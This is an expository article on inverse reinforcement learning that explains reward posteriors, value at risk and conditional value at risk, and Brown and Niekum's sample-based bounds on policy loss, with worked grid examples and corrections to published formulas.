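# Bounding and limiting policy risk with sampled reward functions

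## What do demonstrations leave unknown, and how is the risk measured?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. A learning system observes someone performing a task and looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and it explains the behaviour if the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. The system can then search for ways to score well itself, including in situations the person never demonstrated. It can also learn from preferences instead of demonstrations, in which case the person compares two attempts at the task and marks the better one.

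Several reward functions will usually explain the same demonstrations while disagreeing about actions the demonstrator never took. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well under one of them may therefore do very badly under another. Bayesian methods represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. In practice they work with a large set of reward functions drawn from it, called reward samples. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses such samples to bound how much a given policy might lose. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL; Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses them to choose a policy that balances average performance against performance in the bad cases. Both results depend on the source of the posterior and on the measure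 chosen for bad performance.

### Tasks, policies and returns

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Each run of the policy produces a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, and the return of that run is $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$. The expected return $\rho(\pi, R)$ is the average return over any randomness in the starting state, the transitions, and the policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system is given every part of the MDP except $R$.

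Most of the work on sampled rewards assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature might record whether a cell is red, or how close a car is to its neighbour. If $\phi(s)$ is the vector of features in state $s$ and $w$ the vector of weights, then

$$R(s) = w^\top \phi(s), \qquad \rho(\pi, R) = w^\top \mu_\pi, \qquad \mu_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

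The vector $\mu_\pi$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward weights, so finding the policy's expected return under ten thousand candidate rewards requires computing $\mu_\pi$ once and then taking ten thousand dot products.

Brown and Niekum correctly remark that linearity does not limit expressiveness, since the features can be arbitrary nonlinear functions of the state, but what the reward can represent then depends on which features are chosen. If the person cares about something that no feature captures, no choice of weights can represent it. Giving every state and action its own feature rules nothing out, but leaves a great many weights to infer.

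For example, an agent has to cross a floor of white and red cells to reach an exit. The shortcut crosses three white cells and one red cell, and the detour crosses eight white cells. The features are "white cells entered" and "red cells entered", so without discounting the feature expectations are (3, 1) for the shortcut and (8, 0) for the detour. If the reward is $-1$ for entering a white cell and $-c$ for entering a red cell, the weights are $(-1, -c)$ and the returns are $-3 - c$ for the shortcut and $-8$ for the detour. The shortcut is better whenever $c$ is below 5.

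The trouble is that the agent is unsure of $c$. Suppose its demonstrations leave three possibilities, with the probabilities below.

| Cost of a red cell | Posterior probability | Return of the shortcut | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −4 | −8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −6 | −8 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −23 | −8 |

The shortcut's return averages −6.5 over the posterior, and the detour's averages −8. An agent that maximizes only the average return takes the shortcut, but one time in ten the shortcut's penalty is almost three times the detour's.

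The numbers are invented, but the situation is a simplified version of an experiment in the BROIL paper. In that experiment, the demonstrator stayed on white cells on the way to the exit, which is evidence of some preference for white over red. The demonstration included no actions from the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out runs through red cells. It did not show how bad red cells are, or whether they are bad enough to justify taking the longer route.

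### Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any optimal behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use this case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* to illustrate how ill-posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour is. They trace the question back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function from an optimal controller. Ng and Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which already names degeneracy as a key issue.

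One might hope that the difficulty would vanish with enough data. It does not. Cao and his co-authors suppose that an observer has learned the demonstrator's policy exactly, down to the probability of every action in every state, and that the demonstrator maximizes expected return plus a bonus for randomness. Let $\beta$ stand for the inverse temperature, which is high when the demonstrator strongly favours better actions. Their theorem then states that one can pick any number $v(s)$ for each state, with no restriction, and the reward

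$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

will reproduce the observed policy. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, while the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state have to sum to 1. That leaves $n$ free. A grid of 100 states with four actions has 400 unknown rewards and 300 constraints. Intuitively, a person who steps onto a cell may like the cell or may like where it leads, and the choice reveals only the two together.

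Much of this freedom is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so no action can change it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for a noisily rational demonstrator, the only other freedom is in how a reward is spread across an action's possible successor states, provided its average stays the same.

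More reward functions are compatible with a perfectly optimal demonstrator than with a noisy one, because a noisy demonstrator's error rate carries information about how much better one action is than another. If someone picks the second-best action nearly half the time, it cannot be much worse than the best one. A demonstrator who never errs reveals which action is best but not by how much. The extra information from errors is only as good as the assumption about the noise. Skalse and his co-authors make that point about comparisons between trajectories, where their results depend heavily on the exact form of the decision noise and on unlimited data.

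Ambiguity about the reward often does not matter to someone who only wants a good policy. If every reward that fits the data has the same optimal policy, the system can pick any of them. Skalse and colleagues show that, with infinite data, most data sources are informative enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data arose. A real set of demonstrations, however, is small and may never pass near the fork between shortcut and detour. If the transition probabilities change between training and use, and rewards may depend on the successor state, the fitted reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the two environments differ. Cao and colleagues show that a second environment can also help, because observing a demonstrator with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to an additive constant.

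Shaping moves the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it changes each return but not the difference between two policies' returns. A claim about how far one policy falls short of another is therefore more reliable than a claim about a single return. Multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change its optimal policies, but it makes every shortfall ten times larger, so a shortfall of "5" means nothing until the units are fixed. Brown and Niekum fix the units by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. In the route example, the white cell's cost of exactly 1 fixes them.

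Restricting the reward to a few features removes much of the freedom that Cao's theorem describes, because most shaped versions of a reward need features that are not on the list. The restriction does not help with limited data or with a wrong assumption about how rewards and behaviour are linked. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the second problem misspecification. It is separate from ambiguity, which remains even when the model of the human is correct.

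### A probability distribution over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps all the candidate rewards and weighs them. It starts from a prior $P(R)$, an assessment of how plausible each reward function is before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ of the demonstrations $D$ under that reward:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R)\,P(D \mid R), \qquad P(D \mid R) = \prod_{i} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_R(s_i, a_i)\big)}{\sum_{b} \exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_R(s_i, b)\big)}.$$

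Here $(s_i, a_i)$ is the $i$-th state-action pair in the demonstrations, and $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, if the reward is $R$. The fraction is a softmax, also called the Boltzmann-rational model: the demonstrator may choose any action but chooses better ones exponentially more often. At $\beta = 0$ the model describes someone acting at random, and the demonstrations carry no information. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches someone who never makes a mistake. (Brown and Niekum write $c$ for this parameter.)

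In the route example, suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to red costing 1, 3 and 20, and then sees the demonstrator take the detour at the fork. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax gives that choice a probability of about 0.02 if red costs 1, about 0.12 if red costs 3, and almost 1 if red costs 20. Multiplying by the agent's current beliefs and rescaling yields 0.07, 0.24 and 0.68, so a single observation has made 20 the most likely cost. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same observation raises the probability that red costs 20 only from 0.10 to 0.18, since a demonstrator this erratic might well have taken the detour for no reason. The choice of $\beta$ therefore largely determines how quickly the tail of the posterior grows or shrinks. Everything below uses the original probabilities, from before the agent saw anyone at the fork.

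The likelihood is a product over separate state-action pairs, so the demonstrations need not be complete or even connected runs. They also need not be optimal. The prior can include domain knowledge, but Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and left the effect of other choices to later work. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) keeps the basic model of a linear reward and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, but it computes the action values with a softened form of planning and allows different demonstrators to have different weights.

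The posterior is known only up to a constant, an integral over all reward functions that can rarely be computed. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling doesn't need the constant because it uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, in which the constant cancels. In its simplest form, the sampler starts from some weight vector $w$ and proposes a nearby one, $w'$. It solves the MDP under $w'$ to obtain the action values, computes likelihood times prior, and divides by the same product for $w$. If the ratio is above 1, the sampler moves to $w'$; otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio. It then records its current weights, whether or not it moved, and repeats. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to the region's posterior probability, so the recorded weights serve as reward samples. Brown and Niekum restrict the proposals to weights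 whose absolute values sum to 1, and they reduce computation by starting each new planning problem from the previous solution.

Because each step starts from the last, early samples reflect the arbitrary starting point, and neighbouring samples resemble one another, so a thousand recorded samples can be worth far fewer independent ones. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes typical precautions of 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 steps, depending on the environment, with every other sample kept. Planning is the larger computational burden, since each proposal requires solving the MDP again. MCMC can draw from the true posterior, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it scales poorly as the number of reward parameters grows.

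The result is a list of weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$, each with probability $1/N$. In the route example, a list of 1,000 vectors would hold roughly 600 in which the penalty for red is 1, 300 in which it is 3, and 100 in which it is 20.

### Doubt about the reward and chance in the world

There are two kinds of uncertainty about how a policy will turn out. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about a fact that more information could settle, such as the penalty for entering a red cell. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment, such as whether the agent slips on a wet floor, and it remains however well one knows the task. Methods built on reward samples measure only epistemic uncertainty.

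Suppose the penalty for a red cell were drawn independently at each crossing, with known probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for penalties of 1, 3 and 20. Over a hundred trips, the shortcut would return about −650 in total and the detour −800. In the original example, the penalty is fixed but unknown, so a hundred trips by the shortcut return −400, −600 or −2,300, and the probability of −2,300 is still one in ten. Repeating the trip averages out chance but not a mistaken belief about what the person wants, because the agent makes the same mistake every time.

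Brown and colleagues use BROIL to address epistemic risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) does the same and extends the method to continuous control. Both papers contrast it with risk-sensitive imitation learning, which assumes a cautious demonstrator and tries to match that person's attitude to chance. In BROIL, the random quantity is $\rho(\pi, R)$, with $R$ drawn from the posterior. Only the reward varies, because the expectation inside $\rho$ has already averaged over slips, starting states and coin flips.

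A measure of epistemic risk can miss disasters that happen by chance. Suppose a policy crosses a bridge that collapses one time in a hundred, and every reward sample assigns −1,000 to a collapse. The bridge then contributes −10 to the expected return under every sample. Because this contribution doesn't vary, the bridge adds nothing to the measured risk, and the policy may look safe despite the chance of collapse.

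### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Reward samples turn a policy into a distribution of expected returns, and a risk measure condenses the bad end of that distribution into a number. Value at risk (VaR) comes from finance. For a return $X$, where lower is worse, and a risk level $\alpha$ near 1,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The VaR is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.90$, the shortcut's VaR is −6, because its return is −6 or better with probability exactly 0.9. The detour's VaR is −8.

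Papers use different conventions for VaR, which can lead to mistakes. Brown and Niekum apply it to policy loss, the best achievable return under a reward function minus the policy's return. Higher losses are worse, so the bad tail is on the right and VaR is the ordinary $\alpha$-quantile, $\inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$. Negating a loss gives a return whose VaR is the negative of the loss's VaR, so the two definitions agree up to sign. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) labels its columns by the size of the tail, so its "0.05-VaR" is the 5th percentile of a policy's return, or VaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ as defined above. From here on, $\alpha$ is near 1, the tail has probability $1 - \alpha$, and lower returns and higher losses are worse.

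Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average outcome within the worst $1 - \alpha$ of cases. For the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.90$, the worst tenth of the posterior consists entirely of the hypothesis that red carries a penalty of 20, so CVaR is −23. The detour's CVaR is −8, the same as its VaR, because its return does not depend on the penalty for red. The shortcut is therefore better than the detour by VaR (−6 against −8) but much worse by CVaR (−23 against −8).

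Textbooks often define CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR. That works for continuous distributions and fails for a finite list of samples, where a whole lump of probability can sit exactly at the VaR. In the example the condition "at or below −6" takes in the hypotheses with costs 3 and 20, which together have probability 0.4, and the conditional average is −10.25. This is the average over the worst 40 per cent, not the worst 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a formula that holds in both cases. For returns it reads

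$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\Big).$$

In the formula, $\sigma$ acts as a threshold. The expectation is the average amount by which returns fall short of it, and dividing by $1 - \alpha$ spreads that shortfall over the tail alone. Javed and colleagues show that if $\sigma$ equals VaR and the distribution is continuous, the bracket reduces to the conditional average of the textbook definition. Maximizing over $\sigma$ sets the threshold at VaR. Raising $\sigma$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts $P(X < \sigma)/(1-\alpha)$ times as much through the second, so the bracket grows until the probability below the threshold reaches $1 - \alpha$, as it does at VaR. For the shortcut, $\sigma = -6$ gives $-6 - 10 \times (0.1 \times 17) = -23$. Raising $\sigma$ to −4 lowers the bracket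 to −29, and any value between −23 and −6 also gives −23.

In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev stress that one calculation gives both VaR and CVaR, and that a portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low VaR. For returns, CVaR is never above VaR, so a policy with an acceptable CVaR also has an acceptable VaR. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), deals with distributions built from scenarios and finite samples, the form a reward posterior takes after MCMC. When a lump of probability straddles the edge of the tail, CVaR counts only part of it. In *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) describe CVaR in the general case as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. At $\alpha = 0.80$, the worst fifth of the shortcut's distribution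 is half −23 and half −6, so CVaR is −14.5.

### What is wrong with value at risk

The most serious complaint against VaR is that it does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its quantile are. If the worst possible cost of a red cell rises from 20 to 2,000, the shortcut's VaR at $\alpha = 0.90$ stays at −6, while its CVaR falls from −23 to −2,003. This nearly disqualifies VaR for tasks with rare catastrophes, because the catastrophe may lie entirely in the part of the distribution that VaR leaves out.

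The same feature makes VaR jump. The shortcut's VaR is −6 at $\alpha = 0.90$ and −23 at 0.91, so the ranking of the routes reverses with a change in $\alpha$ too small for anyone to justify. CVaR changes continuously with $\alpha$, from the average of −6.5 at $\alpha = 0$ through −14.5 at 0.80 to −23 at 0.90. It ranks the detour higher at every level above 0.375, so the decision between these two routes hardly depends on the exact choice of $\alpha$.

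VaR also fails subadditivity, a condition that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath included in their 1999 definition of a coherent risk measure. Subadditivity requires the risk of two things together to be no more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose the floor also has blue cells, whose cost is independent of red's and has the same distribution. Measured as a loss at $\alpha = 0.90$, one red cell has a VaR of 3, and so does one blue cell. A route that crosses one of each should therefore have a VaR of at most 6. But the probability that neither colour costs 20 is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the 90th percentile falls among the cases in which one of them does, and the route's VaR is 21. A designer who checked each unfamiliar surface separately against a limit of 3 would approve both, even though the route's VaR is seven times that limit. CVaR satisfies the condition here, since it is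 20 for each cell and 24.1 for the pair, well under 40.

This failure also affects the search for a good policy. Suppose one policy crosses a single red cell and another crosses a single blue one, each with a return VaR of −3. A third policy tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Under any given reward, its expected return is the average of theirs, but its VaR is −10.5. A concave measure would give the mixture a value of at least −3. Without concavity, an optimizer can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. CVaR is concave, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik rely on this when they turn their problem into a linear program.

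Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied how to choose a policy by a percentile of its performance when the parameters of the MDP are uncertain. Choosing a policy by its VaR under a reward posterior is one such problem, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the percentile criterion as aversion to epistemic uncertainty. Later papers credit Delage and Mannor with proving that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The result applies to uncertainty of a general form, but some special cases are easier. If the reward weights follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then a policy's return is also normal, and its VaR is $\bar w^\top \mu_\pi - z_\alpha \sqrt{\mu_\pi^\top \Sigma\, \mu_\pi}$,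 where $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile. For $\alpha$ above one half, this expression is concave in $\mu_\pi$, which makes the search tractable. A posterior that consists of a list of MCMC samples does not have this normal form.

The hardness lies in searching for a policy. Anyone with the reward samples can assess a fixed policy by computing its return under each sample, sorting the returns and reading off the quantile.

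## How do reward samples give a bound on a policy's loss?

Sorting the sampled outcomes and taking a quantile only estimates VaR, and an unlucky set of samples can make the estimate too low. Brown and Niekum add a margin for that error. Their method takes a set of demonstrations and an evaluation policy, the policy whose performance someone wants to bound. This policy can come from any source, such as hand-tuning by an engineer or learning from the same demonstrations. The method returns a number that, with a chosen confidence, is at least as high as the VaR of the policy's loss. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the number is too high, the robot can request more demonstrations before it touches a patient.

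### From reward samples to losses

In symbols, the policy loss of $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ is

$$L(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} \rho(\pi', R) - \rho(\pi, R).$$

The loss is zero if $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ and positive otherwise. It compares $\pi$ with the best policy for $R$, regardless of what the demonstrator did, so the demonstrations can be incomplete or flawed. They can also begin in only a few of the policy's possible starting states, since $\rho$ averages over all of them. The calculation has four steps.

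1. Draw reward samples $R_1, \dots, R_N$ from the reward posterior by MCMC.
2. Compute the loss $Z_i = L(\pi, R_i)$ of the evaluation policy under each sample.
3. Sort the losses into ascending order, $Y_1 \le Y_2 \le \dots \le Y_N$.
4. Return $Y_k$, where the rank $k$ depends on $N$, on the risk level $\alpha$ and on a confidence parameter $\delta$.

In this method, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the samples happen to be so mild that $Y_k$ falls below the posterior's true VaR.

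Brown and Niekum restrict the sampler to weight vectors whose absolute values sum to 1, which make up the L1 unit sphere. With two features, this is a diamond with corners at 1 and −1 on each axis. To propose a new weight vector, the sampler goes through the pairs of weights and shifts 0.01 of magnitude from one weight to the other, in a random direction. The pair (0.30, −0.20) might become (0.31, −0.19) or (0.29, −0.21). If a shift takes a weight past zero, its sign flips. In the grid experiments, the sampler took 10,000 steps. Brown and Niekum dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, which left about 495 reward samples.

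They also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because they found that the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. This discards some evidence, since under the Boltzmann model a demonstrator who makes the same choice ten times has supplied ten observations.

Which policy looks safer can depend on how the reward weights are scaled. The losses below are for the two routes across the floor of white and red cells, first with the penalty for a white cell fixed at 1, as before, and then with the weights rescaled so that their absolute values sum to 1.

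| Cost of a red cell | Posterior probability | Shortcut's loss, white cell = 1 | Detour's loss, white cell = 1 | Shortcut's loss, rescaled | Detour's loss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 15 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 0.95$, the shortcut's VaR is 15 and the detour's is 4 in the original units. After rescaling, they are 0.71 and 2, so the shortcut looks safer. Rescaling divides the losses by 2 if the penalty for a red cell is 1 but by 21 if the penalty is 20, so it shrinks the large losses that made the shortcut look risky. Each choice of units assumes how much is at stake for a person who detests red cells compared with one who barely minds them. The demonstrations cannot show which assumption is right, because optimal behaviour is the same at every scale. Some normalization is unavoidable, but readers should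 know that a bound from this method is in the rescaled units.

### Which of the sorted losses to return

With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, the natural estimate of VaR is the 950th smallest loss. That estimate falls below the true VaR about half the time, so an upper bound has to use a larger sampled loss.

Write $\nu$ for the true VaR of the loss, and suppose for now that the loss has a continuous distribution. Each sampled loss then falls below $\nu$ with probability $\alpha$. If the samples are independent, which MCMC samples are only approximately, the number $B$ that fall below $\nu$ has a binomial distribution with $N$ trials and success probability $\alpha$. The $k$-th smallest loss is at least $\nu$ exactly when fewer than $k$ samples fall below $\nu$. Therefore

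$$P(\nu \le Y_k) = P(B \le k-1) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i},$$

and the method needs the smallest $k$ for which this probability is at least $1-\delta$. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the loss distribution, though it does need a policy that someone fixed before drawing the samples.

Brown and Niekum's printed sum runs from $i = 1$ to $k$ (they write $j$ for the rank), but it should run from $0$ to $k-1$. Omitting the $i = 0$ term makes no practical difference, since the chance that none of 1,000 samples falls below $\nu$ is $0.05^{1000}$. Including the $i = k$ term is a mistake because when $k$ samples fall below $\nu$, $Y_k$ is one of them and the bound fails. OpenTURNS's *Exact quantile confidence interval based on order statistics* and EnvStats' *Estimate Quantiles of a Distribution Nonparametrically*, which are documentation pages for statistical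 software, both give the correct upper limit.

The slip carries over into the formula that Brown and Niekum use in practice, which replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one:

$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil.$$

Here $z_{1-\delta}$ is the standard normal quantile, 1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$. With $N = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the bracket is $950 + 11.34 - 0.5 = 960.84$, so $k = 961$. The exact sum gives a confidence of 94.0 per cent at rank 961 and 95.7 per cent at rank 962, so the correct rank is 962. The table of ranks in OpenTURNS's *Estimating a quantile by Wilks' method* also gives 962. Changing the $-\tfrac12$ to $+\tfrac12$ corrects the formula.

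With 1,000 samples, the error is harmless because the 961st and 962nd losses will usually be almost equal. It matters when there are few samples. For $N = 30$, the published formula gives $k = 30$, which selects the largest loss in the list. The nominal confidence is 95 per cent, but the probability that the largest of 30 losses is at least $\nu$ is only 78.5 per cent.

Policy losses rarely have the continuous distribution assumed above. A good policy is exactly optimal under many of the reward samples, so the sorted list of losses often starts with a long run of zeros. According to EnvStats, when the distribution allows such ties, the probability that $Y_k$ is at least $\nu$ is greater than or equal to the binomial sum. Ties can therefore make the bound more conservative, but it still holds with at least the stated confidence.

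Brown and Niekum suggest that CVaR or another risk measure could replace VaR in their method. CVaR is easy to estimate from the same list of losses, but the confidence argument for VaR does not apply to it. That argument relies on counting how many samples fall on each side of a threshold, whereas CVaR depends on the size of the losses beyond the threshold, and the list may not include the worst of them.

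### How many samples the bound needs

If $N$ is too small, no rank is high enough. The most cautious choice is the largest loss, $Y_N$, which falls below $\nu$ only if all $N$ samples do. That happens with probability $\alpha^N$, so a bound exists only if

$$\alpha^N \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln \alpha}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this requires at least 59 independent samples at $\alpha = 0.95$, 299 at $\alpha = 0.99$ and 2,995 at $\alpha = 0.999$. The count grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$, because the samples must include at least one case from the tail.

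A bound from the minimum number of samples is valid but crude. For a continuous distribution, $Y_k$ lies on average at the quantile $k/(N+1)$. The largest of 59 losses is therefore on average at the 98.3rd percentile, well above the 95th percentile it is meant to bound, while the 962nd of 1,000 is at the 96.1st. Nuclear engineers call this calculation Wilks' formula and use it to bound the results of reactor simulations from a limited number of runs. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The limit from 59 samples was 2.313, about 41 per cent too high. The second largest of 93 samples gave 2.115, and the third largest of 124 gave 2.034. Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found that a limit set by the single largest value fluctuates by as much as the uncertainty it is supposed to measure, and recommends using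 a value ranked below the second largest.

Brown and Niekum's grid experiments use roughly 495 samples, well above the minimum at $\alpha = 0.95$. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the bound is the second largest loss in the list, so it depends on one or two extreme reward functions.

### Bounds that do without a posterior

Brown and Niekum compare their method with two bounds that use only the demonstrator's feature expectations. Both bounds work because, with a linear reward, policies with similar feature expectations have similar returns.

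Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed finding a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Let $\Delta = \mu_{\text{demo}} - \mu_\pi$ be the difference between the two vectors of feature expectations. If the demonstrator is optimal for the true weights $w$, the policy loss is $w^\top \Delta$, which is at most $\lVert w \rVert_2 \lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so $\lVert w \rVert_2 \le 1$ and the loss is at most $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$, the Euclidean length of $\Delta$.

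Brown and Niekum tighten this by finding the worst weights directly. If the absolute weights must sum to 1, an adversary who wants to make $w^\top \Delta$ as large as possible puts the entire weight on the feature with the largest difference, with the matching sign. The result is

$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert_1 = 1} w^\top \Delta = \max_j |\Delta_j|,$$

which never exceeds $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$. They call this the worst-case feature count bound. It is easy to compute and requires no assumption about which rewards are likely.

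The adversary often chooses an implausible reward function. Suppose the demonstrator takes the detour, with feature expectations (8, 0), and the evaluation policy takes the shortcut, with (3, 1). The differences are 5 white cells and −1 red cell, so the bound is 5. The reward function that produces this bound gives 1 for every white cell entered and 0 for every red cell. Someone with that reward would wander on white cells and never head for the exit, so the demonstration is strong evidence against it. A posterior would give such a reward function almost no probability, but the feature-count bound cannot exclude it.

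The bound also requires $\mu_{\text{demo}}$, which the system can only estimate by averaging over the demonstrated runs. With few runs, the estimate may be far off, and the computed worst case is then not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Partial demonstrations can't be used for this estimate because they don't give feature totals for a whole run.

Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on the estimation error. It concerns the average of $m$ independent quantities with a known range. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total over a run lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the probability that the average over $m$ runs is off by more than $t/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. With $p$ features, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most $p$ times as large. Setting $2p\,e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$, as in the appendix to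 Abbeel and Ng's paper, gives a margin that covers all the features at once:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2p/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

In this bound, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the demonstrated runs are unrepresentative of how the demonstrator usually behaves. Drawing more reward samples reduces the error in Brown and Niekum's method and requires only more computing time. The Hoeffding margin shrinks only if somebody provides more demonstrations, and halving it takes four times as many.

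Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights under which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. Their features range from −1 to 1, which doubles the margin. Their guarantee then has to absorb it three times. The estimated feature expectations stand in for the true ones when the algorithm looks for the best policy and again when it measures that policy against the demonstrator, and stopping after a finite number of rounds adds a third error of the same size. If planning is exact and the runs are long, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most

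$$\varepsilon = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2p}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the demonstrator is optimal, this is a bound on policy loss.

This guarantee covers only policies produced by a particular algorithm. Brown and Niekum apply it to Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which mixes several policies so that their combined feature expectations approach the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire say only that they believe their count of demonstrations also holds for that algorithm. It should, because when the absolute weights sum to 1, an error of a given size in each feature expectation cannot change $w^\top \mu$ by more than that amount.

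### What happened on 200 random grids

Brown and Niekum's main test used 200 randomly generated grids of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, with one feature per type. An agent moved in its intended direction 70 per cent of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The discount factor was 0.9, there was no exit, and runs could start from nine places. For each grid, they drew a true reward at random from the L1 unit sphere, solved the task and recorded optimal demonstrations of 100 steps, taking the starting places in turn. They set the inverse temperature $\beta$ to 100 because the demonstrations were perfect. With noisy demonstrations, setting $\beta$ too high often made the bound too low.

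They judged each bound by its accuracy, which is the proportion of grids on which it exceeded the true policy loss, and by its error, which is the average amount by which it did so. Both measures are necessary because an extremely high bound would be perfectly accurate but have a large error. The evaluation policy was optimal for the most probable reward in the posterior. The feature-count bound was an upper bound on every grid, but the VaR bounds were also highly accurate and much tighter, and they stabilized after only a few demonstrations.

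To compare with the Hoeffding bound, the researchers repeated the test with the policy found by the projection algorithm. All bounds use $\delta = 0.05$, but $\delta$ has a different meaning in each of the two methods.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
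| Syed and Schapire, as published | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |
| Syed and Schapire, recalculated | 101.9 | 45.6 | 34.0 | – |

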